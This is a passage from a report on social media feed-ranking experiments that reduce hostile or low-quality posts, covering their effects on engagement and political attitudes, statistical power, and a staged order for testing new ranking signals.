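| Piccardi and colleagues, on X | Moved hostile political posts down | 1 week | Less time and fewer likes in the published version |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, on three platforms | Hid toxic posts | 6 weeks | Less time, fewer adverts seen |
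| *Nature* study, on Bluesky | Ranked by engagement, by time or for diversity | 8 weeks | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
| Grüning and Katsaros, second Nextdoor trial | Hid offensive posts and comments | 60 days | No significant change |
| YouTube | Lowered tabloid-style videos | 3 months | Down at first, then up |
| Stray and colleagues, on three platforms | Used five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X |
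| Facebook | Removed quality terms | 2 years | Up at first, then down |

Reports of the shortest test differ on whether people used X less. In the 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in use. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes the version later published in *Science*, in which people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted to a slightly higher share of the posts they saw.

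Facebook's and YouTube's tests show that a month can be too short to judge a quality term, because each test would have given the wrong result if it had stopped early. But they mostly concern clickbait, advert-filled sites and tabloid videos, which disappoint the people who click on them. Hostile posts may not disappoint people who enjoy quarrels, so these tests don't show that removing hostility would eventually make up for any early loss of engagement.

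The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the longest test here that aimed at political division, and its effects on use were small. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform's feed already maximizes the time people spend on it. Time on X seemed to rise under every ranking except Diverse Approval, which reduced it.

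That conflicts with the published results of the one-week test on X. People in the longer experiment may have had time to get used to the change, or the results may differ because most of the longer experiment's rankings promoted or added posts people liked, while the one-week test only moved posts down. Nobody has tested the same change for both a week and six months.

The Bluesky study is weaker evidence on this question than its publicity suggests. William Brady, who led it, told Kellogg Insight that the supposed trade-off "may be overstated", and users' greater enjoyment supports that view. But people engaged with emotional, moral or political posts so rarely that the study could rule out only very large changes in that engagement, such as a fall of 50% to 70% or a doubling. The study also excluded people who took part in too few weeks, and a referee noted that somewhat more of those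 excluded had been on the chronological feed.

A platform that removes hostile posts will probably lose some attention at first if it had many of them, and little or none if it had few. We don't yet know whether the attention comes back. Users may also have preferred to spend some of the lost time elsewhere.

A platform can limit what it loses by changing the ranking only where the problem is worst. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. Two other platforms told the workshop that they also rank political and health content differently from other content.

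### Why attitudes barely move

Ranking experiments rarely change broad attitudes by as much as 0.05 standard deviations, partly because they change only a small part of what people see and hear. Nine-tenths of the posts in the X experiment weren't hostile, and the browser extensions didn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. People's answers to questions about the other party also draw on decades of experience.

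Effects this small are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, an experiment needs roughly 16/d² people in each. An effect of 0.1 requires 1,600 people per group, and an effect of 0.03 requires nearly 18,000. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they compared people's answers with their own earlier ones and combined five rankings. A smaller study that finds nothing may have missed a real effect.

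Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) makes the two-degree change on X sound larger by equating it with three years of change in American attitudes. The comparison is a fair guide to size, but those three years of change lasted, whereas the experiment measured people's feelings the day after it ended. If the effect fades within a month, it hasn't reversed the longer-term change.

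A ranking that had small effects on individuals in these experiments could still have a large effect on society, because the experiments didn't change what everyone else posts. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, which is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it. Writers might instead learn to satisfy the classifier without becoming less hostile.

Shifting people's attitudes is also a demanding standard. A change that spares someone a month of abuse is worth having even if their opinion of the other party stays the same. One platform at the workshop said "a narrow scope works": reducing teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers is possible, but raising their general well-being is much harder.

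### The order in which to run the tests

A team adding one of these signals can start with cheap tests that put few people at risk:

1. Ask a random sample of viewers whether the posts they saw were worth their time and whether they attacked anyone. If hostile posts are as rare as on Nextdoor, a filter will change little for the average user, and it makes more sense to help the people who receive most of the abuse.
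2. Score old posts with and without the new signal, as in the test of the reply weight. Readers should check for lost constructive posts as well as hostile ones, given what happened on Bluesky.
3. Try the new ranking on a small random group for two weeks, to find faults and check that people really see less hostility. For a second group, move or hide the same number of posts at random, to separate the effect of the signal from that of disturbing the feed. A small drop in use at this stage is not a reason to stop.
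4. Continue for at least three months, and keep some users on the old ranking for a year or more. Measure return visits, item surveys and loneliness, and look separately at new users and at people who are often attacked.
5. Survey political attitudes only if the sample is big enough to detect a change of a few hundredths of a standard deviation, and question the same people before and after.
6. If the platform has separate communities, assign the ranking to whole communities at random. This comes last because a mistake would affect everyone in them.
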